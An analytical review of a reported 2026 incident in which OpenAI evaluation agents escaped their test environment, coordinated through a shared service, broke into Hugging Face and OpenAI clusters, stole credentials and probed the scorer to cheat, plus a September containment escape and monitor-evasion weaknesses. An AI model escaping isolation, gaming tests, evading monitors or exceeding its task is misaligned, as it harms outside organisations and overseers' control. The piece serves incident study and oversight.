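The accounts give different dates for the start of the incident, mostly because they count from different events. METR starts with the evaluation runs launched from 7 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the agents' passage through other companies' systems before they reached Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the same timeline's figure of "roughly two and a half days" inside Hugging Face, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July.

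Two other differences are harder to explain. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used an OpenAI conference talk to date the company's enquiry as a customer to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) puts OpenAI's first training pause in July, although the company announced it in August. Condon may have counted the pause from when OpenAI stopped work on the research model in July.

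### What the intervals measure

| Interval | Length | What it measures | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting to attribution, late May to 20 July | About 8 weeks | How long OpenAI had some evidence of the underlying problem | The length of the attack |
| Start of the break-in to attribution, 11 to 20 July | 9 days | How long it took to establish who was responsible | How long the harm continued, since Hugging Face ended the break-in on 13 July |
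| Last alert to the first stopped runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | OpenAI's reaction to an alert that it acted on | Its reaction to earlier alerts |
| Attribution to the last reported shutdown, 20 to 29 July | 9 days | How long it took to find and stop every known version of the model family | How long the versions were doing harm |
| Attribution to restart, 20 July to 28 August | 39 days | How long the largest planned run waited after OpenAI knew the cause | The time to a complete repair, or to closure |

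Hugging Face responded quickly and OpenAI slowly in the nine days from break-in to attribution. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the attacker remained unidentified for about a week, which matches the seven days between Hugging Face cutting off access and the attribution.

The 39 days are even harder to interpret. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the incident and partly because its next model, Astra, might have dangerous cyber capabilities. Some of the delay might therefore have happened without any attack. A company could also shorten this interval by restarting with less evidence, so a lower number would not necessarily mean a better response.

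### Warnings that led to no declaration

By late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents in an isolated environment reach the internet and exchange messages with agents on other tasks. Neither should ever happen, so OpenAI, unlike the retailer, had no ordinary level of errors to allow for. A single confirmed case of either was enough to declare an incident.

The alert of 27 June is more instructive because people investigated it and got the facts largely right. They linked it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared service as a message board. But knowing where the activity came from did not show that it was harmless. Under the retailer's standard, activity from a hacking test counts as a false alarm only if the test allowed that particular activity. The mistake is understandable, since responders expect to see attempts to break into software during an evaluation like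 ExploitGym.

Eight days later, the shared service failed and OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders of that response did not understand why the message board mattered, although on-call staff had identified it in June. OpenAI has not explained how the information got lost. If a record had stayed open from 27 June, with an owner and a deadline, the July responders could have found the information there.

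OpenAI then restored the evaluations too early. Responders had contained the incident well by preserving the service's storage, rebuilding the service and withdrawing the credentials that agents had misused. But before resuming, they also needed evidence that agents had no other way to reach the internet or contact one another. Three attempts by agents to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Even if those attempts had been independent tests, three failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, by the same 95% calculation that the retailer uses for clean tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

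A staged return might have caught this. OpenAI could have started a few agents, watched all traffic leaving the test environment, and stopped them at the first unexpected connection. Nothing in the technical report suggests that it did so.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that some of these missed warnings "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter post of the same day it writes that they "should have". "Should have" fits the evidence better, at least for the alert that staff had already traced to the agents.

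### Two companies with parts of the same evidence

Hugging Face contained the attack before it had identified the attacker. It closed the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. By 16 July it had publicly described these steps and said that it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data, and that it did not know which model had driven the agents. This first notice was useful because it kept the unknowns separate from the findings.

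Hugging Face contained the incident on its own systems, but the agents kept working inside OpenAI's systems until 19 July. Hugging Face could not stop them there.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to use language models to analyse the attack logs, but commercial providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They recommend choosing and checking such a model before an incident.

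Hugging Face also promised that severe alerts would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, so slow paging may have delayed the response, although the company does not say so.

The agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, triggered OpenAI's decisive alert on 19 July. If the agents had stopped after losing access to Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role in the attack.

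On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These matches were strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its involvement the next day.

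It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If it had the name by 16 July, asking OpenAI directly might have settled the matter several days sooner. The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. In an incident involving an unknown AI agent, customers that run such agents would do well to offer their own server names and accounts for comparison, as well as ask about their data.

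### Stopping every version of the model

OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored credentials and other secrets. An automatic stop would have been worth some false alarms.

By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs, sharply restricted the research environment's network access, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and stopped another version that had been receiving little traffic.

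The report of 23 July was therefore incomplete. A team can prove that no suspect version is running only if it has a full list of versions, and a version with little traffic is easy to leave out.

OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, encrypted the main model and withdrew access to it. This strict quarantine also limited the investigation. METR's reviewers could not question the model that had caused most of the trouble, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. A quarantine record could allow limited experiments on an isolated copy, with a named person approving each one. Investigators could then test explanations for the model's behaviour instead of relying only on old records.

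### The evidence for restarting

OpenAI identified several causes. No model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and their training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating or for probing the systems around them. The message board let them combine their discoveries.

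The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. The technical report describes a search for solutions to the tasks. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but thought the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's shorter post partly agrees, and adds that its version of the scorer never checked for this. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

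This affects which fix to choose. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive that METR describes. OpenAI's plan to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely is more promising, since it would help whichever explanation is correct.

OpenAI also did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during these evaluations, although it used this safeguard elsewhere. The company says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so this is not a fair test of how the monitors will handle something new. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody acted on an alert on 27 June.

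On 26 August, OpenAI said its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it collected more evidence from smaller runs and evaluations. The run restarted two days later. OpenAI had probably been gathering evidence for weeks, but its August publications give no pass mark, number of tests or limit on misbehaviour for the decision to restart.

Agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could reportedly fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its products. This supports using those controls in evaluations. It is weaker evidence of how well they would work during a training run, when the model and its behaviour are still changing.

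### Limits of the outside review

The METR and Redwood review could not fill this gap. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records that the reviewers examined came from 7 July onwards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) give the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sighting in May and the events of 19 July. The review also did not cover OpenAI's response, its safeguards or its planned repairs, even for dates within the period.

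The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received a broader set of 1,196, and they revised their report substantially. The extra access improved the review and showed how much the first conclusions had depended on which records OpenAI's search selected.

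There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says these analysis agents made errors and sometimes accepted the attacking agents' point of view too readily. It found no case in which they lied, but could not rule out that they had.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although METR says the published version notes any important removals. One reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. That would be a better model for judging a company's response. METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent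 root cause investigations*. METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see which parts caused the behaviour.

The review provides good evidence about what the agents did and why, but almost none about whether OpenAI was ready to resume training, and METR did not claim that it was.

### Changes to OpenAI's incident response

OpenAI announced a new procedure for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what an AI system's developers or users intended). The next table compares the procedure's main parts with the steps that went wrong.

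| Change | Earlier failure that it addresses | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Severity levels for signs such as attempts to leave a test environment or contact other agents | The sighting in late May led to no declaration | In development |
| Round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts, with a pause expected unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The run continued after the alert of 27 June | In use |
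| A clearer list of teams that must join a response | The leaders on 5 July did not understand the message board | Planned |
| Clear authority to stop work, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart | Evaluations resumed on 7 July without enough evidence | Planned |
| Tools that can stop evaluations across the company by task or type of agent | Stopping the runs on 19 July took hours to begin | In development |
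| Automatic termination if nobody answers a page | Responders may be absent or too slow | In development |

The 30-minute rule is the best of these because it reverses the burden of proof, so staff no longer need to prove that an agent is dangerous before they stop it. But the rule depends on what counts as a false alert. On 27 June, staff could have explained the alert within half an hour and still let the run continue. OpenAI should count an alert as false only if the forbidden activity did not happen, not because somebody knows which evaluation produced it.

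The announced procedure also specifies who can approve a restart, but not what evidence approval requires. It includes no watch period and no conditions for closing or reopening an incident. OpenAI may have such rules internally, but the events of September show why they are needed.

### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training run that should have blocked it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error and reports that OpenAI contained the incident. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed.

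OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Condon links the pause to a different disclosure on 25 September, about agents that had exceeded their instructions while using US government websites during the summer. TechSpot links it to the training run. OpenAI's own chronology supports TechSpot, because it puts the start of the pause 11 days before the 1 October restart. That would be 20 September, five days before the disclosure. OpenAI may have widened the pause later that week.

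Under the retailer's rule, an old incident reopens if new harm shows that a statement in its closing record was false. OpenAI has not published a closing record for the Hugging Face incident, but its August reports suggest what such a record might have contained.

| Possible closing statement | Effect of the September incident | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym can no longer run | None known, because this was a training run | New incident |
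| OpenAI has repaired the software flaws that the agents used in July | A configuration error does not disprove it | New incident |
| High-risk work has no direct or indirect route to the open internet | Disproved, if this training run counted as high-risk | Reopen the old incident |
| Responders can stop any run quickly | Disproved, if the kill switch failed as reported | Reopen the old incident |

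OpenAI could not fairly have made the last statement in August because it was still developing the tools to stop runs. So by the retailer's standards, the Hugging Face incident was not ready to close when the September incident happened.

The September event should still have its own record rather than be treated as a recurrence of the Hugging Face attack. It involved a different kind of work and had a different immediate cause, and none of the reports describes an attack on an outside company. The return of internet access on 8 July is a much clearer recurrence, because the same evaluations resumed and their agents soon regained the access OpenAI had just removed.

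Both incidents point to a wider weakness that OpenAI had not fixed. Its models could find gaps in their isolation systems faster than its staff could find and close those gaps. This weakness needs its own, longer-lasting record, like the one Salomon and colleagues propose for agents with excessive authority. OpenAI could then close each incident while keeping the record of the wider weakness open.

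The summer incidents on government websites were partly a different kind of failure. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it on another site without being told to. Better isolation might have prevented the posting, but these agents were supposed to be using outside websites, so the main problem was that they exceeded their task. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Anyone counting recurrences would first need to sort those cases by cause.

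OpenAI's evidence for the October restart was better than what it published in August, but still incomplete. OpenAI directed teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

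That claim is narrow. It would still be true if there were routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would notice only after an agent had reached the internet. The quoted statement also omits how many attempts were made and whether the agents tried again after the repairs. Finding faults is useful, but the evidence for a restart has to come from testing the repaired system.

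On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses found in an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in its products, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

A reasonable condition for closing the wider record would be a new round of escape attempts on the repaired systems, with outsiders choosing the attempts and OpenAI fixing the number in advance. OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents, so even a rare escape matters, and a few dozen attempts without an escape would not be enough. OpenAI would also have to repeat the round whenever it introduced a more capable model.
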